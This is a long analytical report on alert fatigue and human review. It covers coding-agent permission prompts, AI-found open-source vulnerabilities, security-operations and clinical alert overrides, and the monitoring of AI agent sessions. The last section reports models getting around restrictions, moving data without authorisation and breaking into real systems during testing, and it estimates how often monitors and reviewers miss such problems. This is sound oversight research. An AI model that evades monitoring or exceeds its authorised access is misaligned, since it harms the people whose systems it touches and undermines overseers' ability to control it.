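*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Most respondents were very worried about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, but awareness of the risks was not associated with more careful approval. Developers in safety-critical work reported approving without close review more often than others for six of seven types of action.

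Developers can review code after the agent has finished, at a time that suits them, and reject what they don't like. But a permission prompt interrupts them, and they have to judge a command before seeing what it does.

### Reviewing changes afterwards

Zhong and colleagues built a system, YoloFS, that makes reviewing an agent's actions more like reviewing code. It holds back the agent's changes to files until the user accepts them. The agent can run a command, inspect the resulting changes and undo them if something went wrong. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and can keep or discard the changes.

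Agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and it interrupted users less. The user still has to read the final list of changes, and a tired developer could accept a long list as quickly as a prompt. But the list shows what happened to the files, which is easier to judge than a shell script.

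Undoing a change does not help once a secret has left the computer. Leaks of passwords, keys and other secrets made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues classified. YoloFS therefore still asks before a program reads sensitive files such as login keys, and names the file in the prompt. This limits interruptions to irreversible decisions that the user can understand.

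## AI-found vulnerabilities: correct reports that stay unfixed

Answering a permission prompt takes seconds, but acting on a report of a security flaw can take days, because somebody has to reproduce the flaw, then write, test and release a patch. AI models now find thousands of flaws in open-source software. Security firms have checked several thousand of these findings and judged more than nine in ten to be real. In the largest effort to find flaws this way, maintainers have fixed only about one in eight of those reported to them, so false positives can't be the main reason most remain unfixed.

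### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that selected organisations could find and fix vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) before similar AI models became widely available. About 50 partners used a model called Claude Mythos Preview on their own software. Anthropic also ran it on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers then had to deal with the results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains describe the process:

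1. The model finds a possible flaw and adds it to a list of candidates.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, judges whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report.
3. The project's maintainers receive the report privately. They normally have 90 days before the details become public.
4. A maintainer writes and releases a patch.

Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers without the second step, sometimes because the maintainers ask for the unchecked list.

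By May, the firms (and in a few cases Anthropic) had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and judged 94.2% to be real. This definition of "real" is generous because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code.

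The next table compares the dashboard's two counts. Coopersmith (2026) posted the May totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* and pointed out that "disclosed" means reported to maintainers, not made public. The May figure for checked reports is calculated by subtraction.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
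| Reported after a firm's check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without that check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

Maintainers had answered 3,635 of the reports (71%) by November, so most of them had at least seen what they were sent.

There is also a backlog of findings that have not been sent to maintainers. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, more than three times the number of checked reports sent. Some of the unsent findings were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

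### Why so few patches?

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why reports were still counted as unfixed. Many reports were early in their 90-day window, some maintainers had probably released patches without announcing them, and the people receiving the reports were overloaded. Several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to design patches. High-severity and critical bugs took two weeks to patch on average.

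The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

Anthropic now reveals details once a finding's disclosure window closes. Until then it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that nobody altered the text but doesn't show that the finding is correct. The public record also went without an update from 22 May until about the end of August, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. VulnCheck, a security company, noticed several patches that seemed to predate Anthropic's report, which would mean the report didn't prompt them. Three of the dashboard's totals fell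 in November because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many of the reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings.

The low number of patches isn't suspicious in itself, since older programmes have had similar results. But how recent the reports are no longer explains much of it. Even if all 629 patches were for reports sent by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have been unpatched more than five months later. Removing duplicates would lower that figure somewhat.

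Severity explains part of the pattern. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical bugs reported to them (14%) and 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Maintainers with little time would sensibly fix the serious bugs first. Some of the others may never be worth fixing, like many of the FindBugs warnings at Google. So the fact that a correct report stays unfixed is, on its own, weak evidence that maintainers lack the time to fix it.

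The requests to slow down are better evidence, and so is the experience of organisations that fix their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a less capable model. Anthropic attributes the difference from open-source projects largely to their usual reliance on volunteers for fixes. Neither figure includes the number of findings left unfixed, so fix rates can't be calculated from them.

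### Bulk reports and selected reports

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI can do in vulnerability research, compares programmes by how their reports reach the code's owner. Two of them, OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, rely on fuzzing, feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something crashes. Their figures predate the use of language models to find bugs.

| Programme | How reports reach the owner | Reported | Fixed |
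| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSS-Fuzz (Google), within 90 days | Built into the owner's workflow | 23,907 | 71% |
| Project Zero (Google's security researchers), 2019–2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep (Google's AI agent) | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain (AI system) | Selected reports | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot (Linux kernel), within 90 days | Bulk reports | 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet (the security company Trail of Bits) | Bulk reports | 2,118 | 24% |
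| Anthropic, checked by a firm | Bulk reports | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk reports | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW (AI agent), through the HackerOne platform | Bulk reports | 1,060 | 12% |

The syzbot row best separates false positives from limited developer capacity as reasons that reports stay unfixed. Its reports start from crashes that actually happened, so few can be false positives, yet kernel developers fixed only about a quarter within 90 days. The figures cover 2019 to 2023, so a surge in AI-found bugs can't explain the low share.

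The gap between bulk and selected reports is harder to interpret. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports. A programme that sends 87 reports can choose flaws that deserve a fix, while one that sends 5,000 will include many that don't. Projects that build OSS-Fuzz into their own testing have also chosen to receive its findings. Every report in the OSS-Fuzz and syzbot figures had 90 days to be fixed, whereas some in Anthropic's were only days old, so Anthropic's share of fixed reports should rise. Maintainers of MCP servers tried to repair 77% of confirmed vulnerabilities, but those reports were also few and mostly serious enough to be listed in a national database.

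Although the reports in the two Anthropic rows came from the same programme, they differ in severity as well as in human checking, because the firms check the serious findings first. The May figures imply that about 76% of the checked reports were high or critical severity, compared with 16% of those sent directly. If maintainers had fixed 14% of serious bugs and 2% of the others, however the report arrived, they would have fixed about 11% of the checked reports and 4% of the direct ones. Severity alone could therefore produce a nearly threefold gap, although the gap in November was fivefold.

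The direct reports also contain an unknown number of false positives. They would explain the whole gap only if about four in five of those reports were false. That seems unlikely because the firms confirm 94% of the findings they review, though the unchecked findings may well be less accurate.

A growing backlog of unfixed reports can be easy to miss in other statistics. The number of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Over the same period, Lbath and colleagues found no clear change in how long fixes take. In a sample from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software vendors, the median time to a fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. That median covers only fixed cases, so it would stay the same if vendors left more reports unanswered.

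### What happened at curl

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, have received both kinds of AI report. In a May 2025 post that Willison quoted, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project had yet to see one valid security report made with AI help, and promised to ban anyone who sent "AI slop". Stenberg said each report occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours each, so a single worthless report could take 1.5 to 12 hours of work. About 5% of the reports in 2025 described a vulnerability.

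The project stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Fewer reports arrived at first, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, noted that slop had already turned up in the new inbox. The reports then improved, and *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) put the confirmed share at around 16% by April. In October, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg) called the slop "practically gone" since the spring and described the new problem as "high volume, high quality". All of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI.

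Ending the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but better AI tools probably mattered more. Liu and colleagues found a similar improvement across 101 open-source projects. Among reports involving AI that got a clear verdict, the share maintainers accepted as valid rose by 4.9 percentage points per quarter.

Reports can be high quality even when most of them don't describe vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, counted seven reports that week, and the team confirmed one. Many of the other reports that spring concerned ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. An engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on the code in cooperation with OpenAI and found 22 issues, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reported that the team was treating one of them as a vulnerability.

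Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the clearest breakdown of 45 findings from an AI scan. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The last finding had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The scan's precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for bugs of any kind.

A scan of curl with Mythos Preview in May did worse than the 94% on Anthropic's dashboard. Of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities it listed, the curl team accepted one, of low severity, and called another an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives about documented behaviour. Five findings are too few to estimate a rate, and curl is one of the most heavily tested programs of its kind. But no security firm had filtered this list, and the people judging it knew the code.

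By May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, double the rate of 2025. Stenberg had to verify each report and judge how much it mattered. If it was a vulnerability, Stenberg also wrote a patch, worked out when the bug had entered the code, drafted a public advisory and kept the reporter informed. This took up nearly every working day. In May, 12 confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, and by mid-June there were 18.

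The team kept fixing them, partly out of pride and partly because some of its members sell support for curl. Better reports had increased the workload in one respect, because acting on a correct report takes longer than refuting a wrong one. Stenberg worried about colleagues burning out and considered cutting back on hours.

Stenberg explains that since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low and medium vulnerabilities as public GitHub issues, and keeps only high and critical ones private. As of May, its last high-severity vulnerability had been published in October 2023, so most future reports should be public. More people can then help with them, though attackers can read them too.

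### A trial with 53 reports

Liu and colleagues also tried to write AI-assisted reports that maintainers would accept. Their main dataset contains 120,918 bug reports from January 2024 to September 2026, including 396 about bugs that AI discovered. Maintainers replied to fewer than one in five of these 396 within 30 days. Of the 160 that closed within 90 days, 96 did so without a clear verdict. The researchers suspect that maintainers see little reason to investigate a theoretical flaw when no user has run into it and nobody is available to answer questions.

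For the trial, they submitted 53 reports of bugs found by AI-driven fuzzing, and followed three rules:

- Each report named the affected version and component, and gave the smallest input that triggered the bug, the commands to run and the resulting error.
- The submitter reran the test on the latest version, and colleagues checked that the test itself wasn't misusing the software.
- The report disclosed the use of AI, and the submitter remained responsible for answering the maintainers.

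Maintainers accepted 37 of the 53 (70%) and rejected two, so they accepted 95% of those they decided. Most of the other 14 had no clear verdict yet. The researchers compare the 70% with 25.5% in the main dataset, apparently for the bugs AI had discovered.

This result is encouraging, but we can't tell from it which rule helped, or how much. The trial had no control group, and fuzzing produces a concrete failure that maintainers can see for themselves. In the main dataset, 73% of the decided reports from fuzzing were valid even without these rules. The trial measured whether maintainers agreed that a bug was real, but did not report how many bugs they fixed.

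### Which remedies have measured effects?

Anthropic's human-checked reports had a much higher fix rate than its direct ones, which suggests that checking helps, but much of the difference may be due to severity. Checking spares maintainers the work of refuting false reports, which was curl's main problem in 2025, but it doesn't give them more time to fix the real ones.

**Proof of the fault** helps show that a report is correct. In the main dataset, Liu and colleagues found that the odds of a report being judged valid were 2.25 times as high when the reporter had used AI to reproduce the bug. Some of this increase is probably selection, since only people with a real bug can reproduce it. Using AI to write the report made no clear difference. The proof also needs checking, since maintainers rejected eight of 34 test cases known to be written by AI (24%), compared with 5% of other test cases.

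Lbath and colleagues found two reward programmes that now require proof, but no measurement of whether it leads to more fixes. The syzbot figures suggest that evidence of a real crash is often not enough to get a bug fixed.

The evidence for **supplying a patch** is somewhat better. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for AI-written patches with human review as "moderate". Maintainers merged every patch that one AI agent submitted for the Linux kernel, although these only adapted existing fixes to older versions. Maintainers also merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet. Only 24% of that programme's reports led to a fix, so most reports evidently had no patch that maintainers accepted.

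Patches can also be wrong, and reviewing them takes time. Liu and colleagues counted 83 proposed fixes that were explicitly AI-generated. Maintainers used 14 of them (17%), compared with 21% of other proposed fixes, and the gap was wider after adjusting for when the reports were made. Nobody seems to have sent comparable reports with and without a patch and compared how many were fixed. A programme as large as Anthropic's could easily do this by choosing at random which reports include a patch.

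Some maintainers asked for **fewer reports**, but the effect of this has not been tested separately either. The selected programmes sent few reports and had high fix rates, but they also chose better reports. Holding reports back is risky because other people may find the same flaw. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious vulnerabilities that it had not yet reported. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Combining duplicates and sending the most serious findings first would reduce the load without leaving maintainers unaware of dangerous flaws.

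More paid help for maintainers would address the shortage directly. Stenberg wants companies that depend on curl to fund more developers, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August. Lbath and colleagues likewise advise funders to spend more on review and patches than on further findings, but describe this as their own deduction, which has not been tested against the records.

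## Security operations centres and hospitals: people employed to answer alerts

Open-source maintainers handle security reports on top of their other work, whereas analysts in security operations centres are employed mainly to answer alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. Hospital clinicians are employed to treat patients, but they often have to respond to an alert before they can prescribe a drug. Analysts and clinicians both dismiss most of their alerts, often for good reason.

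### How the queue works

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, describe how a typical security operations centre works. Firewalls, antivirus programs and other detectors send alerts to a central system, which combines related ones and puts the results in a queue. An analyst takes an alert, looks for supporting evidence, and either closes it or escalates it to more experienced staff. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day at large scale, and only a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins.

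An alert can also go unanswered after one tier escalates it to the next. In 2013, attackers installed malware at the American retailer Target to steal customers' card data. A detector flagged the malware, and analysts in Bangalore escalated the alert to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. Most centres avoid automatic responses because responding to a false alarm could disrupt the business.

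Employing people to answer alerts also creates incentives that developers don't usually face. Some centres judge analysts by how many alerts they close, which rewards quick decisions. In centres that work for outside customers, analysts can instead pass on too many alerts because they fear fines or looking incompetent. One engineer said that most are "afraid not to raise them to the customer", so the customer has to sort the doubtful alerts.

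### Wrong alerts and harmless activity

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven centres, most of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often raised false positives and two disagreed. One said about one in 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

The 99% in the paper's title is one interviewee's estimate, not a measurement. Interviewees also used "false positive" to mean two things, one of which is an alert that is simply wrong. For example, a customer of one centre sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command that deletes a table, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack.

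The other is what one interviewee called a "benign trigger", where the rule works as intended but the activity is legitimate. One centre spent time investigating a surge in network traffic that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the tool, even though the networking team sat next to them.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most reported false positives are benign triggers, though this rests on interviewees' impressions. A better rule could fix the furniture problem, but a rule based only on network traffic can't take account of what a colleague installed that morning. `Bash(python:*)` in a disposable container is a benign trigger in this sense.

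The term also covers some things that aren't benign. Another interviewee's example was outdated versions of Java, which many companies keep despite known vulnerabilities. An attacker could still exploit them, so these companies have accepted a risk. A linter that lets developers dismiss findings should therefore distinguish "the rule is wrong", "this is harmless here" and "we accept the risk". Someone needs to revisit the last two if circumstances change.

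The reasons people give may be unreliable, though. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed real alerts from one centre to 12 of its employees. The employees correctly judged whether the alert was a real problem in 83% of cases, but could rarely justify their answer correctly. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a tool's maintainers shouldn't rely too heavily on the explanation attached to a dismissal, even when the dismissal is right.

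### Language models in the queue

Field studies mostly describe how analysts use language models, not how well the models sort alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* summarises a study that followed 45 analysts at a single organisation for ten months. Of their 3,090 queries to GPT-4, 31% were about understanding or writing commands and 22% were about writing or editing text. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) adds that the analysts still made the decisions themselves. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reports that analysts made little use in practice of another tool, which explained its verdicts, and that it did not make them more accurate.

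The best evidence on sorting alerts comes from a randomised experiment in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). It tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported by employees as possible phishing (attempts to trick the reader into giving up passwords or money). Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside the company, and each judged 25 real emails.

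One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the top. A second group got the emails in the same order but didn't know about the agent. The control group got them in random order. Bono also planted two wrong verdicts in each queue, one of each kind, with plausible reasons attached. The table compares the first group with the control group.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Correct answers, verdict shown | Correct answers, control group |
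| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 54% | 83% |

The agent's correct verdicts stopped analysts from raising many false alarms. But when it wrongly labelled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. Part of that gap may come from the order of the emails, since these sat among harmless ones in the first group's queue.

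Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent considers harmless, because analysts will probably agree with it anyway. Skipping those emails also accounts for most of the reported gain, in which analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the original sample. If 80% of its malicious verdicts were right and it caught 80% of malicious emails, which is close to what Microsoft measured on larger samples, analysts would find five times as many.

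The case for skipping the emails the agent closes is weaker than Bono suggests. At 80% accuracy, the agent would wrongly close a fifth of malicious emails, and analysts would confirm 88% of the rest, so the centre would catch about 70%. If analysts also read the closed emails and caught 54% of the agent's misses, the centre would catch about 81%. Reading them would take a lot of time, because most reported emails are harmless. Whether it is worth the time depends on how much damage a missed email can do.

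Tests of models working alone give very different results. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 real attacks in a set of 100 alerts and correctly dismissed 46 of the 50 false ones. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) used a simulated organisation that also had legitimate but unexpected changes, such as a reorganisation or a new service. A language model closed about 90% of the false positives, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it could see evidence of an attack. Of the 39 attacks that the detectors had caught, 12 to 17 disappeared entirely from the analysts' queue.

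The models and data differ, so the surprises may not explain the whole gap. Still, a working centre has plenty of surprises, and real attacks made up a far larger share of alerts in the first test than in a normal queue. If one alert in 100 were real and Claude kept the same error rates, about 89% of the alerts it passed on would be false alarms.

### When clinicians override a drug alert

When a clinician orders a drug, the hospital's software checks it against the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, a wrong dose or a dangerous interaction with another drug. The clinician can change the order or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a list.

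*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020.

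An override can be the right decision, for example if the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction. Many of the studies therefore had pharmacists or doctors review a sample of overrides against written criteria. The ranges in the table come from the individual studies that Poly and colleagues list, and some differ from the ranges in their summary.

| What the alert concerned | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
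| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Duplicate prescription | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Clinicians in many hospitals overrode allergy and kidney alerts at similarly high rates, but reviewers nearly always agreed with the allergy overrides and often disagreed with the kidney ones. A high override rate therefore doesn't show whether clinicians are careless or the alerts are bad.

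*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* examines whether primary care clinicians were right to override drug interaction alerts. Clinicians in practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals received 24,849 of these alerts over three years and accepted 40% of them. The researchers took the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and picked eight overrides from each at random. They judged 338 of the 496 (68%) appropriate. Many of the inappropriate overrides exposed patients to serious risks, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The 68% figure may not apply to clinicians who override alerts less often.

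Inappropriate overrides are associated with more harm than appropriate ones. One intensive care study that Poly and colleagues describe found 16.5 potential or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. At those rates, if 80 of every 100 overrides were appropriate, about two injuries would follow the 80 and about three would follow the other 20. An appropriate override can still precede an injury because the best available drug may be risky. The study can't show that obeying the alerts would have prevented the injuries, since the patients and drugs differed between the two groups.

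The reasons clinicians choose from the list are weak evidence of what they do next. "Will monitor" is among the most common, and doctors at the Saudi hospital gave it for a third of their overrides. Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirmed that doctors monitored the patient. Similarly, the developers at Beko who had to label review comments could choose "Resolved" without changing any code.

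### More reminders, fewer accepted

Ancker and colleagues studied why clinicians dismiss alerts, using records of about 1.27 million reminders, for things such as vaccinations and screening tests, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more per visit and when more of them were repeats. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for the rest. Those with an above-median share of repeats accepted 17.0%, compared with 25.4% for the rest. Clinicians with more patients or more visits did not accept fewer reminders, which suggests that the problem was not simply overwork.

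The 30% drop in acceptance rate per extra reminder, mentioned earlier, is large enough to cancel the benefit of sending one more. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. If a fourth reminder cut the rate to 14%, the clinician would accept 0.56 per visit, and a fifth would reduce this to 0.49. The extra reminders would slightly reduce the amount of recommended care patients get.

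This assumes that the extra reminders cause the drop, which the study can't establish because it compared different clinicians, and those with more reminders also had different patients. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, whereas overload should have made them accept fewer. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference, such as having patients who take many drugs, explains this result.

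They cite a randomised trial of public health messages that gives better evidence of cause. Each additional message per week reduced people's odds of remembering a message's content by 41%, although remembering a message is not the same as acting on it.

After clinicians overrode a reminder, they overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient in the same year. For drug alerts, the figure was 99.9%. Fatigue may not be the cause, because a doctor who had a good reason to override an alert in March probably still had it in June.

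The evidence for habituation was weaker. Apart from the flu reminder, acceptance of the six new reminders either rose for about six months and then slowly fell or followed no clear pattern. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from 2026, still describes overriding as potentially habitual. That may be true of drug alerts, but acceptance of them was already so close to zero that Ancker and colleagues could hardly have detected a further fall.

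Timing matters too. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record, and clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed such alerts because they had opened the record to do something else. One wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

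Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that removed irrelevant alerts. The share of alerts that pharmacists overrode then fell from 93% to 86%, so the share they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%.

A higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that pharmacists paid more attention. If they accept 70 of 1,000 alerts, their acceptance rate is 7%. If the hospital then removes 500 alerts that they always override, they accept the same 70 out of 500, or 14%. To find out whether behaviour changed, a hospital would have to compare how often pharmacists accepted the remaining alerts before and after the change. The same applies to a linter whose fix rate rises after its makers drop some rules. Even if developers fix no more than before, they save the time they spent dismissing findings from the dropped rules.

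A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units in 2018 and 2019 measured how often staff gave patients high-risk drug combinations, an outcome closer to harm. The units switched at different times to software that warned only about combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. Across 9,887 patients, staff gave 26.2 of these combinations per 1,000 doses of medicine with the new software and 35.6 without it. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% interval 5% to 18%).

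This is good evidence that a short list of relevant alerts can change what people do. It is weaker evidence for removing alerts, because four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the new software gave them more. The trial also measured risky combinations, not injuries.

When nobody removes bad alerts, staff may do it themselves. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30. In some cases, staff ignored or turned off alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse.

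### What carries over to software teams

The finding about repeated alerts is probably the one that applies best to linters. A linter that runs on every change can report `Bash(python:*)` hundreds of times to a developer who has already decided to keep it. It would be better to store that decision and report the finding again only when something relevant changes, such as the settings file or the machine where the agent runs. This is safer than the broad suppressions in the Python projects, which sometimes hid warnings that the developers who added them had never seen.

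Software teams could also copy the practice of reviewing a random sample of dismissals. A few hundred would show which rules developers dismiss correctly and which dangers they underestimate. Reviewers would need agreed standards, though. In the hospital studies, reviewers who used written criteria agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. When Kapner and colleagues compared a person's and a model's verdicts on disputed agent settings, the kappa was only 0.23. Those cases were harder than a random sample would be, but linter makers probably also need clearer criteria for when a broad permission is acceptable.

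The percentages themselves don't carry over to developers. A clinician faces the same question with each new patient, while a developer who narrows a permission may never have to think about it again, which makes the fix more worthwhile.

Security analysts can often settle whether an alert is real by searching the logs for signs of an attack. Developers can't use logs to dismiss a linter finding about a broad permission, because the permission may be dangerous even if no agent has ever misused it. Many software teams also have nobody to escalate a doubtful finding to, so the developer who gets it has to decide alone.

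## Human review of flagged AI behaviour: capacity, delay and legal duties

AI companies now run their own queues of alerts about what agents have done for customers, for the company's engineers or in tests. A linter finding about `Bash(python:*)` describes something an agent could do, whereas a flag in one of these queues points to a particular session and its commands. This makes the flag easier to check, but the agent has often finished by the time anyone reads it.

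A typical scheme has four steps:

1. An automated monitor, often a language model, reads the record of each session and scores how suspicious it looks.
2. Sessions that score above a threshold enter a queue.
3. A person reads each flagged session and decides whether something went wrong.
4. Someone with the authority to act stops the agent, withdraws its access, warns anyone affected or changes the system.

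A real problem can get lost at any of four steps. The monitor may score it too low, nobody may review it, the reviewer may misjudge it, or the next team may do nothing, as happened at Target after analysts escalated the alert.

### What AI companies publish

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff testing the monitor. No real session reached the highest severity level. Two specialist teams reviewed the alerts, which averaged about seven a day. If each alert took six minutes to read, the day's alerts would take about 40 minutes, so the teams could probably read every one properly.

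OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is weaker evidence of high recall than it sounds, because employees can report only what they notice, and the comparison leaves out anything that both they and the monitor missed.

Anthropic's figures also count only the cases its monitoring caught. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises the monitoring results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model was found getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. The first figure could still mean almost 100 cases per million responses. If the monitor caught only half of the cases, the true rates would be twice the measured ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) adds that testers tried to defeat only one key component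 of the monitoring system, so their results can't show how often a problem would get through all four steps.

Anthropic has also searched old records for problems that nobody caught at the time. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some models broke into real systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a July search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

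Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Eight people each reading for six hours a day, at six minutes per transcript, would have needed more than 50 years to review the 9.2 million, so only software can do the first review at that volume, and people see the transcripts it passes on.

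Companies mostly publish how many sessions they monitored and how many they flagged. Few seem to publish the number of reviewers, the time from flag to decision or the share of flags that prove correct. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company's reviewers keep up with the flags.

### Eight reviewers and 1,000 flags a day

An example shows how much these missing figures matter. Suppose a company's agents run 200,000 sessions a day, 100 of which contain a real problem. If the monitor has 90% recall and flags 0.5% of all sessions, the queue receives 1,000 flags a day, 90 of them real, which is a precision of 9%.

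At six minutes per flag, reading the whole queue takes 100 hours. The company has eight reviewers who can each read for six hours a day. They have 48 hours between them, enough for 480 flags. If they pick flags at random and recognise 80% of the real problems they read, then

share of real problems caught = monitor recall × share of flags read × share recognised = 0.90 × 0.48 × 0.80 ≈ 35%

About two-thirds of the problems would get through, even though the company could truthfully say that its monitor catches 90% of them and that trained people review its flags. Of the 100 real problems, the monitor misses ten, reviewers never read the flags for about 47, and they misjudge about nine.

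The next table changes one part of the scheme at a time. The recall figures for the other thresholds and the number of real problems among the highest scores are also assumptions.

| Change | Flags per day | Flags read | Real problems flagged | Real problems caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 480 | 90 | 35 |
| Lower threshold | 2,000 | 480 | 95 | 18 |
| Higher threshold | 400 | 400 | 70 | 56 |
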